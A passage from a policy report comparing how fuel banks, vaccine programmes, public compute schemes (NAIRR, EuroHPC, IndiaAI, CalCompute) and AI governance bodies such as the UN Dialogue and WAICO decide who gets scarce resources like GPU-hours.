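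- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the fuel supply to one of its power stations.
- It can't get fuel on the market, from another government or by any other means.
- The IAEA's latest safeguards report found that it had not diverted any declared nuclear material.
- The Board isn't considering any safeguards problem in that country.
- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which lets the IAEA check that the fuel stays in peaceful use.

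The IAEA's Director General decides whether a request meets the criteria and keeps the Board informed. The country must pay the full cost of restocking the bank and may use the fuel only in a power reactor.

### Do fixed criteria end the bargaining?

The International Atomic Energy Agency's rules for its reserve of low-enriched uranium seem to remove much of the bargaining over who gets fuel. The Board doesn't vote on requests, so a government can't demand a favour in exchange for its support. Anyone can check whether a country has a safeguards agreement, but the Director General still has to judge whether the circumstances are exceptional and whether the country has really tried every other source.

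The criterion about safeguards problems still lets the Board affect who gets fuel, because a country can't receive any while the Board has such a problem under consideration. Governments that wanted to keep fuel from a rival could therefore try to get its safeguards record onto the Board's agenda before it applied. The criterion has a good purpose, which is to keep uranium from countries under suspicion, but it makes the outcome depend partly on what a political body chooses to discuss.

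Nobody knows how well the criteria would work in a crisis. The plant that stores the fuel said no country had requested any since the bank opened (The Astana Times, *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*). The bank may have reassured countries just by existing, or the market may have worked well enough that they didn't need reassurance.

The five criteria also determine only who is eligible. They don't provide a way to divide the fuel if two eligible countries each want 60 of the 90 tonnes. Such a conflict is unlikely because recipients pay full price and have to try all other suppliers first. The IAEA insists that the bank must not distort the commercial market. Free compute would attract many more applicants, and most of them might be eligible. A compute group could probably agree on eligibility criteria in advance, as the IAEA's members did, but it would still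 need a way to rank the applicants who met them.

### Reserving something that doesn't keep

Compute is much harder to hold in reserve than uranium, which will still be there next year if nobody requests it this year. At $3 per GPU-hour, $150 million would rent 50 million hours, enough to run about 5,700 chips for a year. If the group kept those chips idle for an emergency that never came, it would have nothing left at the end of the year.

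Buying chips for a reserve wouldn't help much, because chips bought when the fuel bank opened would now be seven years old. Lending the machines out until an emergency would cause the same interruptions as lending out reserved national shares.

Vaccines are a closer parallel to compute because they expire. About 9% of COVAX's doses went unused before they reached any country, a loss that several people at the partner agencies considered acceptable in a pandemic. Countries also felt pressure to use doses before they expired, and COVAX sometimes sent more than they could absorb. Some lacked cold storage or the right syringes. Laboratories without engineers or prepared data would waste GPU-hours in a similar way. COVAX asked countries to forecast their needs, but the forecasts were often wrong. A compute programme might do better to release hours in small batches and send a laboratory more once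 it had used the last batch.

Options are another way to avoid waste. More than half of the supply COVAX secured was in options, which let Gavi buy doses without having to. When demand fell, Gavi could leave the options unused. A compute fund could likewise keep its money in the bank and pay cloud companies a fee for the right to rent machines at an agreed price.

The group would most want to use its options during a shortage, when a supplier would also have the most reason to serve someone else first. COVAX had contracts with manufacturers in 2021 and still waited behind richer buyers. Itad recommends that future vaccine contracts require manufacturers to disclose their delivery queues. A compute group would want the same disclosure, a fixed delivery date, and a penalty larger than the profit a cloud company could make by selling the hours to someone else.

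## Who decides in existing public compute programmes?

Public computing programmes for researchers existed before the rush for AI chips, and they often divide the work between several organisations. In XSEDE, an earlier American scheme, the National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for the machines and separate service providers ran them. XSEDE managed applications on NSF's behalf, according to its *XRAC Reviewer Manual*. Newer AI programmes have kept much of this division, but they differ in how much say they give to funders, companies and users.

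### How much researchers ask for, and how long they wait

In Canada's public computing programme, GPU time is scarcer than ordinary processor time. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) received 702 projects in its competition for 2025–26, 32 more than the year before. On average, it awarded 84% of the ordinary processor time that applicants requested but only 31% of the GPU time. The shortage may be smaller than these figures suggest, because applicants who expect a cut have a reason to ask for more than they need.

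Australia's national merit scheme received 245 applications for 2026, totalling more than 2.2 billion compute hours. That was nearly three times the amount on offer, according to the Pawsey Supercomputing Research Centre's *Record Demand Highlights Australia’s Growing Need for Supercomputing Power*.

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) reports that it served over 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the total at about 900 after two and a half years. The average therefore rose from about 22 a month in the first 18 months to about 42 a month over the following year. These figures count only successful applicants, so they don't show how many the pilot turned away.

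Applicants to the pilot typically wait weeks or months. A 2024 version of the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* told people who applied by the 15th of a month to expect a decision by the end of the next month, about six weeks later. By January 2026, the pilot was promising a decision within three months, plus one to three weeks to get started on the machine. Three months is an upper limit, so the typical wait may not have doubled.

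### The plan for NAIRR

A task force of officials, academics and company executives designed NAIRR. The NAIRR Task Force (2023) considered putting a single government agency in charge. That would have made it clear who was responsible, but the agency might have concentrated on its own mission and neglected researchers whom other agencies support.

The task force therefore recommended splitting the work. A steering committee of senior officials from several agencies would set the strategy and choose who supplied the compute. One agency would pay for an operating entity outside the government but would not set the strategy alone. A majority of the task force wanted NSF to be that agency. An office of eight to ten officials would supervise the operating entity from day to day.

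The operating entity would write the detailed procedures, build the website where researchers apply, and organise the review of applications. Universities, national laboratories and companies would run the machines. The task force borrowed this arrangement from large American physics facilities, where one agency looks after the core and partners pay for the experimental stations around it.

Researchers could get compute in two ways. In the first, each agency would get a capped amount of credit and decide which researchers received it. The cap could depend on how much AI research the agency supported, how much compute it contributed, or how many requests it received. Agencies might argue about the caps, but they wouldn't have to agree on each other's awards.

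Under the second route, researchers would apply to the operating entity. Its staff would decide small requests, worth about $1,000, in less than two weeks. At the illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour, $1,000 buys about 333 hours. Larger requests would go to review panels, which would meet every three months.

The operating entity's leaders could also give out 5–10% of all resources at their own discretion. The task force intended this for emergencies such as COVID-19, when a quarterly panel would be too slow. A programme that copies this should at least publish each such award and the reason for it.

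The plan is weakest in how it handles complaints. A researcher who thought a panel had treated her unfairly would complain to an ethics board, but the operating entity that ran the panel would also choose the board's members, and the board would report to that entity's managers. The government office would hire an independent evaluator, but the evaluator would assess the whole programme rather than reopen individual cases.

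### How the pilot makes awards

The NAIRR Pilot has a simpler structure, described on its website. The steering committee consists of the federal agencies that contribute resources. It appoints the members of a programme office, which recruits partners and writes the allocation policies. Working groups do the daily work, and one manages applications and reviews.

Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026) explain how the NAIRR Pilot reviews applications in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*. If the laboratory that studies crop disease were in the United States, it could submit a proposal of up to three pages at any time. At least two reviewers would assess it in a roughly monthly round, considering whether the project fits the pilot's priorities, whether the method is feasible, whether the team has the right experience, and whether the project needs the hours requested.

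If the reviewers selected the project, a matching committee would decide where to run it. Every organisation that supplies resources has a representative on this committee, which can change both the machine and the number of hours. The laboratory might ask for 40,000 hours on one system and get 25,000 on another.

Suppliers are useful at this stage because they know what their machines can do and how heavily those machines are used. But they might favour projects that are easy to support or likely to bring good publicity. The earlier review limits this risk, since the committee starts from projects that others have already judged worthwhile.

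The pilot's published structure has no separate body for appeals. A rejected applicant can presumably revise and resubmit the proposal the next month, which is probably quicker than an appeal. But resubmitting doesn't help much if the first rejection came from a biased reviewer, because the same reviewer may see the new version.

The government has also been able to change the pilot's priorities quickly. In 2024, the NAIRR Pilot's first call for proposals gave priority to work on making AI more reliable, private, secure and consistent with society's values, and ranked healthcare and the environment second. By January 2026, one of six priorities covered interpretability, security and trust, and most of the others concerned scientific discovery, automation, simulation, open-source tools and training.

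The NAIRR pilot began under one president's executive order, and the plan for its future follows another president's AI strategy. Unlike the West German ministries that Scharpf studied, the programme office could change course without the consent of those who benefited from the old priorities. That makes NAIRR more adaptable but gives researchers who relied on those priorities little protection.

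### What the donors control

Much of the NAIRR pilot's compute comes from publicly funded systems. The slides by Dahan and colleagues list five of these with a total of 1,360 H100 or similar chips, along with many older ones. Not all of this capacity is reserved for the pilot, since NSF also allocates some of the same machines through another programme.

Companies donate additional resources. Voltage Park, a cloud company, promised one million H100 GPU-hours, according to NSF. That equals about 114 chips running nonstop for a year. Other partners give cloud credits, software or access to their AI models.

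Some donors limit their gifts to certain research topics. In 2025, Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in cloud credits for research on drug discovery, new materials and chip design, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* (2025). The crop-disease laboratory would not have qualified for these credits.

Donors may also see what researchers are planning. Applicants can ask the pilot to hide their proposals from private partners, but only if they request nothing except government-funded resources. A researcher who wanted to use a company's donated credits to look for flaws in that company's models would therefore have to let the company see her plan or do without its credits.

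Donated capacity can also become unavailable. In January 2026, the slides listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "On Pause". Whatever the reason, such a pause reduces the programme's supply of compute without any committee voting for it. The pilot could still use its public machines, but a programme that depended entirely on donations would have had to delay or reject projects.

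### From pilot to operations centre

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is turning it into a permanent programme, according to Government Executive (2026). In September, NSF announced an award of $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

The task force wanted $55–65 million a year for the operating entity, plus $5 million a year for outside evaluation, according to MeriTalk. The new centre gets an average of $7 million a year, about an eighth as much.

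The centre's job is also smaller. It will coordinate NAIRR's suppliers, build a new website, and train and support users. NSF won't pay it to buy or run the main computing hardware, or to hold the competitions that decide which suppliers join NAIRR. For now, the pilot's existing teams handle applications. The centre has 12 months from the award to submit a plan for taking over that work, and any transfer should be complete after 24 months.

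| Task | Task force's plan (2023) | Pilot (from 2024) | Operations centre (from 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | Operating entity writes procedures under the steering committee's oversight | Government programme office | NSF and its partner agencies, with the centre proposing how to run the service |
| Judging applications | Agencies, or panels that the operating entity organises | Reviewers, followed by a matching committee | The pilot's teams, until the centre takes over |
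| Running the machines | Universities, laboratories and companies | Universities, laboratories and companies | Universities, laboratories and companies |
| Hearing complaints | Ethics board that the operating entity appoints | No separate appeals body | A user forum passes on feedback, and NSF reviews the centre's performance |

The user forum improves on the task force's original plan, which would have let the operating entity choose the members of a user committee. NSF instead requires the centre to let users elect the forum's chair and board independently. The forum can only give feedback, but its leaders will be freer to criticise the centre because it doesn't choose them.

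NAIRR also brings people together without involving those who judge applications. In March 2026, Internet2, a networking organisation for universities, convened researchers, policymakers and companies with NSF's support (Internet2, *NAIRR 2026 Annual Meeting*, 2026). Participants could discuss what the programme needed without having to decide who got the next award.

The San Diego and Texas centres will have a conflict of interest if the centre takes over allocation, because both run machines that NAIRR offers to researchers. They could steer the best projects towards their own systems, or difficult users towards someone else's. NSF has reduced this risk by not letting the centre choose suppliers, and could reduce it further by having people from other institutions assign projects to machines.

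People with the right experience often work for organisations that stand to benefit, as with the Global Fund's committees. The head of the Texas centre and a professor at the University of California, San Diego, sat on the task force that designed NAIRR. That isn't evidence of favouritism, since NSF invited open bids more than two years after the task force reported.

### How Europe divides votes and machine time

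EuroHPC gives its funders more formal power. Its governing board consists of the European Commission, which represents the EU, and the participating countries. Industry associations are members of EuroHPC too, but they give advice and don't sit on the board.

Under the 2021 regulation that governs EuroHPC, the board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. The EU has half of the votes and the participating countries share the other half. On general administrative matters, the countries have equal votes and decisions need at least 75% of all votes. On matters such as buying supercomputers, the countries' votes depend on what they contribute.

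The EU can therefore block a general decision by itself, but no single country can. If 35 countries shared half of the votes equally, each would have about 1.4%, and it would take 18 of them to stop a proposal. These voting rules remove most of the hold-out power a country would have under unanimity. They also make the Commission very hard to overrule, which is easier to accept in a body the EU largely pays for than in a forum of equals.

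EuroHPC divides a supercomputer's machine time when it buys the machine, so countries don't have to compete for all of it. The EU's share depends on how much it paid, and the rest goes to the country or group of countries that helped pay for the machine. Half of the time on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, goes to EuroHPC. The countries that helped pay for LUMI divide the other half according to their contributions, and each awards its share under its own procedures.

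A country that wants a larger reserved share of EuroHPC's machine time has to pay more at the start, so the shares are set before any laboratory applies. This works well for countries with money. A global programme for countries with little compute couldn't allocate all its machine time this way, because the countries that most needed it would get the least. EuroHPC's own share partly solves this problem, since researchers in any participating country can compete for it.

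For that share, the governing board sets the access rules, independent experts assess the larger applications, and computing centres host and run the machines. EuroHPC makes the awards, so a government on the board can't veto an award to a rival country's laboratory. An applicant who suspects maladministration can complain to the European Ombudsman, who is independent of EuroHPC. The Ombudsman can investigate and recommend a remedy but can't allocate computing time.

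*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* explains that a 2024 amendment added AI Factories, which adapt EuroHPC's supercomputers for AI training and offer them to European users. When companies gained access in 2025, EuroHPC handled requests according to their size. Small trial projects could get time on a first come, first served basis, requests of up to 50,000 GPU-hours had a fast lane, and larger requests needed a fuller review.

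This seems like a good use of reviewers' time. A queue does less harm here than with satellite frequencies, because each person at the front can take only a little compute. The group still has to decide how much of the pool to set aside for the queue.

### Subsidies in India and a design group in California

India relies mainly on private suppliers. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in 2024, cloud companies bid to join an official list and offer their GPUs through a shared website. The government decides who qualifies for help and pays up to 40% of an eligible user's bill. The suppliers run the machines. According to official figures, more than 38,000 GPUs were on offer by the end of 2025.

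At $3 per GPU-hour, the crop laboratory's 40,000 hours would cost $120,000. With a 40% subsidy, the laboratory would pay $72,000 and the government $48,000. Having to pay gives the laboratory a reason not to ask for more than it needs. But a poor university may not have $72,000, so a programme like this can leave out the people with the least money unless it offers some of them a larger subsidy.

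An AI governance group could copy this model without running a data centre. It would still have to decide who gets the subsidy, and a fixed budget can run out just as a pool of GPU-hours can. A rejected applicant in India can ask a court to review the government's decision, but a voluntary international group would have to create its own process for reviewing decisions.

California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, provides for a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, before it starts operating. Four members come from universities and national laboratories, three from labour organisations, and three from groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists, and four are technical experts. State officials and legislative leaders appoint all 14.

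The consortium's task is to recommend who should govern CalCompute, who should be able to use it, and how it should choose projects. Its report to the legislature is due by 1 January 2027. Under the law, these provisions depend on the legislature providing money, so the deadline doesn't guarantee that the cluster will be built. CalCompute is still a plan and has no record of awards to learn from.

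A consensus group is better suited to writing rules in advance than to making awards, but its members can still have conflicts of interest. Under the law, CalCompute should be placed within the University of California if possible, and the university can also have representatives in the consortium. The university could therefore help write the rules for machines that it later runs and that thousands of its own researchers want to use.

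### How much say users have

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* compares public compute programmes with Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources. It finds that users are still far from governing either NAIRR or EuroHPC. Public programmes do well on monitoring, legal recognition, and dividing work between local and central bodies, but less well at letting users change the rules. The paper warns that such programmes can ease a shortage of compute while the same small group continues to make the decisions.

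The ratings are the author's own judgements, which the paper presents as a map of the field rather than a measurement. Its account of NAIRR also relies on the task force's 2023 plan. The elected user forum should bring NAIRR a little closer to Ostrom's ideal, but the government still makes the rules.

The paper doesn't treat the lack of user control as a defect in itself. Users could still propose general rules without judging each other's applications. For example, the pilot's early guidance set no upper limit on how much a project could request, and a user forum could propose a cap of 200,000 GPU-hours.

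*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) recommends allocating shared compute according to scientific merit, the needs of small firms, and public purposes. Programmes would publish how much of their capacity people used and how much energy and water it took, which would help users judge a programme even if they don't run it. Programmes would also enable users to move their work to another operator.

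Tran labels this a hypothesis, so it still needs testing. Tran also points out that allocation rules can favour institutions that already have money and administrative staff. A large university may employ full-time application writers, while a small college may rely on one lecturer working at weekends. NAIRR's three-page limit probably helps the lecturer, but she must still calculate how many hours of computing time her project needs.

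NAIRR already does some of what Tran wants. It publishes its review criteria and the names of award recipients, and NSF wants the new website to include usage statistics. These statistics would be most useful if they compared awards with actual use. If one group of laboratories regularly received 40,000 hours and used 10,000, outsiders could ask why reviewers kept accepting its estimates. Publishing the figures would make repeated mistakes harder to hide, though it can't show whether a rejected project would have been better.

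### Does anyone decide awards by consensus?

None of these programmes has a rule letting any one member of its governing group veto an individual award. EuroHPC's board is the most similar to the consensus groups that write standards, but it uses consensus for general decisions and can vote when it can't reach consensus. India's government decides who qualifies for its subsidy. In the NAIRR pilot, reviewers assess the applications and the steering committee oversees the programme.

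These programmes also have a clear source of authority. NSF can withhold further money from an operations centre that performs badly, and the Indian government can change the terms of its subsidy. An international forum that distributed compute would have to get that authority from its members, some of which would have laboratories waiting for an award. The forum could copy NAIRR's panels fairly easily, but it would have more difficulty finding someone whom all the members would allow to overrule them.

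The pilot's matching committee comes closest to a group of interested parties that handles individual cases. The slides by Dahan and colleagues give no rule for what happens if its members disagree. A supplier can probably refuse a project that its machine can't handle, which would give it something like a veto over its own system. But under the pilot's guidance, if a chosen system has too little room, the project moves to another that can take it, as far as capacity allows. One supplier's refusal therefore needn't end the project, as it would in a programme with a single cluster.

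## What have AI governance groups delivered so far?

No AI governance group has yet distributed compute at scale. The best-known groups have held meetings, appointed experts, signed a treaty and published reports, and one has funded research grants. Several have also called for wider access to computing power, but these calls can be mistaken for programmes that provide it.

### Two days in Geneva

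The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes it as a "non-negotiating" format. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups meet for two days a year to exchange experience, but they don't draft treaties. The Dialogue received no new money from the UN's regular budget, so it relies on voluntary contributions and help from existing UN organisations.

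The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* includes compute only as a topic for discussion. One of its themes covers building capacity in high-performance computing in developing countries. The same theme refers to using existing UN and multistakeholder mechanisms, which suggests that the members expected other bodies to build that capacity.

The Dialogue's first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Their statements had little in common on principles. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to be grounded in human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, didn't mention human rights. Participants repeatedly raised universal access to AI technology and the ability to set conditions on that access.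 *Dialogue as Governance* suggests that this is the area where the Dialogue could produce some commitments.

That is plausible, since nearly every government can support access in general. Agreeing on conditions is harder. If the EU paid for a pool of GPU-hours, it might want to exclude police projects that use facial recognition, and some recipients might see that as interference. Governments would then disagree about human rights again, this time over eligibility rules.

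The United States and China also arrived with different priorities. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Washington warned against heavy regulation, while Beijing presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality. Open-source models are much easier to give away than compute, but running them still takes chips. Camelli and de Mooij cite an ITU report that found no AI computing hubs in more than 150 countries. If 150 countries split the pool of 1,000,000 GPU-hours equally, each would get about 6,700 GPU-hours, or the use of about nine chips for a month.

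### The vote on the scientific panel

The resolution that created the Dialogue also created a scientific panel to report on AI every year. Member states created the panel by consensus but voted on its first members. On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The United States, which had requested the recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against the list. The United States called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Of the UN's 193 members, 72 cast no vote. At the same meeting, the Assembly appointed two people, one of them American, to a UN oversight unit without a vote.

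Ukraine abstained and had a narrower complaint. It said Russia's nominee had close links with Russian institutions and helped manage a state-owned bank, which could be a conflict of interest. But the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine couldn't oppose one expert without withholding support from the other 39.

ICANN's board also considers its list of grants as a whole. This stops members from trading one name for another, but it leaves them no good way to deal with a real problem with a single grant. A compute programme that approved its awards as a list would need to hear complaints about conflicts of interest before the list reached the members.

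The vote is fairly weak evidence of how governments would behave if they were dividing up compute, because the United States objected to the UN's role in AI, not to its own share of the seats. The result shows why a group needs a way to decide when consensus fails, since otherwise one government could have stopped the panel. It also shows that voting has limits, because a majority can outvote the United States on a list of experts but can't make American companies donate chips.

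### Calls for more than consensus

Before the Geneva meeting, Knight argued in a World Economic Forum article, *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus*, that people should judge the Dialogue by the lasting mechanisms it left behind, not by the strength of its final declaration. Knight heads the Siegel Family Endowment, an American foundation.

Knight uses "infrastructure" mainly to mean networks through which countries can share their failures as well as their successes, trusted channels for reporting safety incidents, and independent capacity to test AI systems, rather than data centres. She also mentions shared technical resources, and testing takes some compute. But a forum could build most of this without dividing a scarce resource among its members.

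Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, propose a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a single agreement with six annexes that governments would begin to prepare over the first two Dialogues. One annex would link regional hubs, shared compute, multilingual datasets, and a voluntary trust fund or system of credits. The others would cover testing of advanced models, information integrity, governments' own use of AI, compatibility between national rules, and options for coordinating institutions.

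They put everything in one agreement because, they argue, cooperation on climate change, migration and health advanced only when governments brought scattered initiatives together. But when the agreement also covers compute, a government that wanted more from the trust fund could withhold its support for model testing until it got it. This is an example of Scharpf's warning that disputes over shares can spread into other decisions. Governments could reduce the risk by adopting each annex separately, although some poorer countries might then fear that rich ones would sign the safety annex and ignore the fund.

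The Dialogue's format excludes negotiation, so governments would have to either change its mandate or negotiate the roadmap elsewhere. A trust fund would then need permanent staff, because applicants for GPU-hours can't wait for an annual meeting, the next of which is in May 2027.

### What WAICO may do

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body for both governance and capacity-building. It is outside the UN system and headquartered in Shanghai. Magliveras, a professor of international law, goes through its founding agreement article by article (2026).

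The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. WAICO's functions include coordinating members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards, cooperating on science and open-source software, and helping members build capacity. Magliveras does not list allocating compute among them.

The closest WAICO comes to distributing compute is a platform to match supply and demand among members. If a Kenyan university needed machine time and a Chinese data centre had some to spare, the platform could put them in touch. The two would still have to agree on a price, and WAICO would not have to choose between a Kenyan and an Ethiopian applicant. India's shared website for GPUs works in a similar way, but the Indian government also pays part of the bill. If WAICO began to subsidise the matches, it would have to decide who got the subsidy.

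WAICO has two organs, a Council of its members and a Secretariat. The Council decides in plenary sessions, which at least two-thirds of the members must attend. It works by consensus, but if every effort to reach consensus fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can pass a proposal. The table shows what these rules require for different numbers of members, assuming nobody abstains.

| Members | Attendance needed | Votes needed at the lowest permitted attendance | Votes needed if everyone attends |
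|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

This rule removes the single-country veto that causes problems under unanimity, but it lets a large group of members ignore a small one. With all 38 members present, 26 could divide a pool of compute among themselves and leave the other 12 with nothing. Players in Miller and Vanberg's experiment did much the same under majority rule.

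Magliveras is more worried about WAICO's early days, because the agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. With three members, two could meet and make decisions for the whole organisation. He fears that WAICO would then be little more than a bilateral arrangement.

The agreement also lets the Council set up subsidiary bodies. If the Council ever distributed compute, it could create a review panel and a separate body for appeals. Without them, the Council itself would write the rules, make the awards and hear the complaints. It still has to write its financial regulations, so it could decide how to divide these roles before any member has an interest in protecting an award.

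### Who would pay for it

WAICO members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. That scale has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries, and WAICO can also consider a member's ability to pay. These contributions might fund a secretariat but would probably not buy many chips.

WAICO can also accept support from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and it can earn money from joint projects. The Council must approve outside support, which may not distort or restrict the organisation's purposes. This helps protect WAICO from donors that want to change its aims. It may do less to prevent ordinary conditions, such as limiting compute credits to health research, because the Council could reasonably decide that these fit WAICO's purposes.

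China is a member of WAICO and the largest potential donor to a WAICO compute pool. The pool would probably depend heavily on China, which has far more AI infrastructure than most of the other signatories. Supplying that compute would then give China more influence than its single vote among 38. A member that wants to leave WAICO must give at least a year's notice.

### From signatures to an organisation

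On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more signed at the end of the month: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)).

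曹 and 孙 reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026) that WAICO had 38 founding members by 9 November. China had become the first country to ratify the agreement three days earlier, when its legislature approved it, leaving two more ratifications needed for it to take effect. A foreign ministry spokesman said that China would push for WAICO to start operating and would focus on practical cooperation with countries in the Global South.

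At the launch, China promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union and ASEAN, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries (Caixin Global, 2026). These are China's own pledges, so it could keep them even if WAICO never opened. They could be valuable, but they don't include a stated number of GPU-hours, even though Cambodia's prime minister asked there for wider access to computing power. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also said at the launch that the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development.

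### How people read WAICO

Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative China launched in 2023, and said every nation needs a seat at the table. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said it could become a leading institution in global AI (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). He also offered to host its Central Asian office. The RCC, a regional communications body six of whose members were among the first signatories, expects WAICO to help balance the interests of advanced countries with those of countries still building their digital capacity (RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026)).

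Outside observers are more cautious. Analysts quoted by TNW see WAICO as a body for developing countries that want an alternative to Western frameworks, such as the EU's AI Act. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries". Magliveras describes WAICO as a project that one state has devised and, so far, carried out, and thinks its future will be in doubt if few countries ratify the agreement. He also accuses the UN of getting lost in meaningless discussions and leaving a gap for others to fill.

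Both readings can be right, because a body that increases China's influence could still give a Tanzanian laboratory something it needs. The supportive statements mostly come from people at the launch or from organisations whose members had just signed, so they are better evidence of what governments hope for than of what WAICO can do. A Council decision that went against China's wishes on something it was funding would be an early sign of WAICO's independence.

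### Expert centres beside a council of governments

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) has a longer record. Fourteen countries and the EU founded it in June 2020, after Canada and France promoted the idea. A council of ministers set its general direction. Working groups of experts from universities, companies and civil society developed projects on subjects such as responsible AI and the future of work. Centres in Montreal and Paris supplied staff and organised much of the work, with support from their host governments. A third centre, in Tokyo, followed in 2024.

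This arrangement let experts work on a project without ministers having to agree on every sentence. In 2021, for example, GPAI experts helped write recommendations on how governments could use AI against climate change. But the projects mostly led to reports and tools that any member could use, and the council never had to choose which countries' laboratories would receive compute.

The centres also show that operations can easily come to depend on a few hosts. A government that pays for a centre can keep it running when other members lose interest, but it can also cut the centre's budget. A cut would harm a computing service more than a report, which remains available after the staff leave.

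In July 2024, GPAI merged its work with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that already hosted its secretariat. The new partnership kept the GPAI name, included all members of both groups (44 at the time) on an equal footing, and combined their expert networks. This reduced duplication, since both groups had been working on similar AI policies, but it brought GPAI's work closer to an organisation that specialises in policy advice and comparable data.

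In 2023, the OECD published guidance to help governments work out how much national compute capacity they need. A country could use it to prepare a better request for GPU-hours, but would have to send that request to another organization.

### The Frontier Model Forum's safety fund

The Frontier Model Forum has come closer to distributing a resource. In October 2023, its founding companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and several philanthropic donors announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent research by academics, research institutions and startups.

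The companies initially had the Meridian Institute, an American nonprofit, administer the fund with advice from a committee of independent experts, AI company staff and experienced grantmakers. Including company staff made some sense because they know which tests of their models would be most informative. It also gave the donors a say in choosing research that might reveal faults in their products.

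In 2025, the Meridian Institute closed and the Forum took over managing the fund. This removed an outside intermediary between the companies and the researchers. It doesn't mean anyone has steered a grant, and outside reviewers can still assess applications. But a researcher who wants to expose a weakness in a member's model now has to apply to that member's industry association. Publishing the reviewers' names, their conflicts of interest and the reasons for each award would make the fund easier for her to trust.

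The closure also shows that separating functions isn't enough if the operator can shut down. The Forum could take over a fund because money and files are much easier to move than a cluster.

The Forum's members don't compete for the awards, but the fund is small. At $3 per GPU-hour, $10 million would rent about 3.3 million hours, enough to run 380 chips for a year, and the researchers also have salaries to pay. The fund is a useful example of a governance group making grants, but it is not a compute programme.

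### An agency that can run projects

The UN Development Programme (UNDP), by contrast, has offices in many developing countries, where it hires staff, buys equipment and runs projects with national governments. In October, Whitehead reported in *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* (2026) that UNDP had signed a partnership with the GSMA, the trade association for mobile network operators. The partnership's stated priority is better access to compute in Africa.

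UNDP still answers to governments through a 36-member executive board. The board approves programmes and budgets, but it doesn't have to reach consensus on each purchase or choose between two university laboratories. A delegate who dislikes a text at the Global Dialogue therefore can't easily delay a UNDP project to get the text changed. UNDP's staff can also run a small service in one country and learn from it before trying it in another.

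The partnership could have its own conflicts of interest. Mobile operators know local networks and may own data centres, so some GSMA members could sell services to projects that their association helps design. UNDP could address this by inviting bids from other suppliers and keeping the GSMA out of the selection. Host governments may also favour particular universities.

So far, the partnership is an agreement to work on access, and it has had little time to provide any. Its first test will be how many GPU-hours African laboratories use, and whether those laboratories include any without connections to a ministry or a mobile operator.

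## Which organisational forms have been proposed for separating convening from allocation?

UNDP already had staff, offices and a board when it agreed to work on compute in Africa, but people designing a new body have to decide who will do each job. Their proposals range from a charity that would only distribute compute to a system that would adjust an AI agent's compute according to how many people support the agent.

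*Just Compute*, a short proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a charity. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* proposes a consortium that would write standards for compute but not allocate it. In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), UN Secretary-General Guterres proposes a platform for donors, a matching service and a fund. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a system for AI agents. The table lists these proposals roughly from the most separation between convening and allocation to the least.

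| Proposal | Writes the rules | Makes awards | Runs the machines | Pays | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Compute | The charity | The charity | The charity, in the original plan | Donors | Not stated |
| International Compute Governance Consortium | Member states | Nobody | Existing owners | Not stated, though the G7 would support its founding | Not stated |
| UN coordination platform | Funders agree on common principles | Each funder | Each project's operator | Each funder | Not stated |
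| UN matching mechanism | Not stated | Companies and recipients, by agreement | Companies | Companies and recipients | Not stated |
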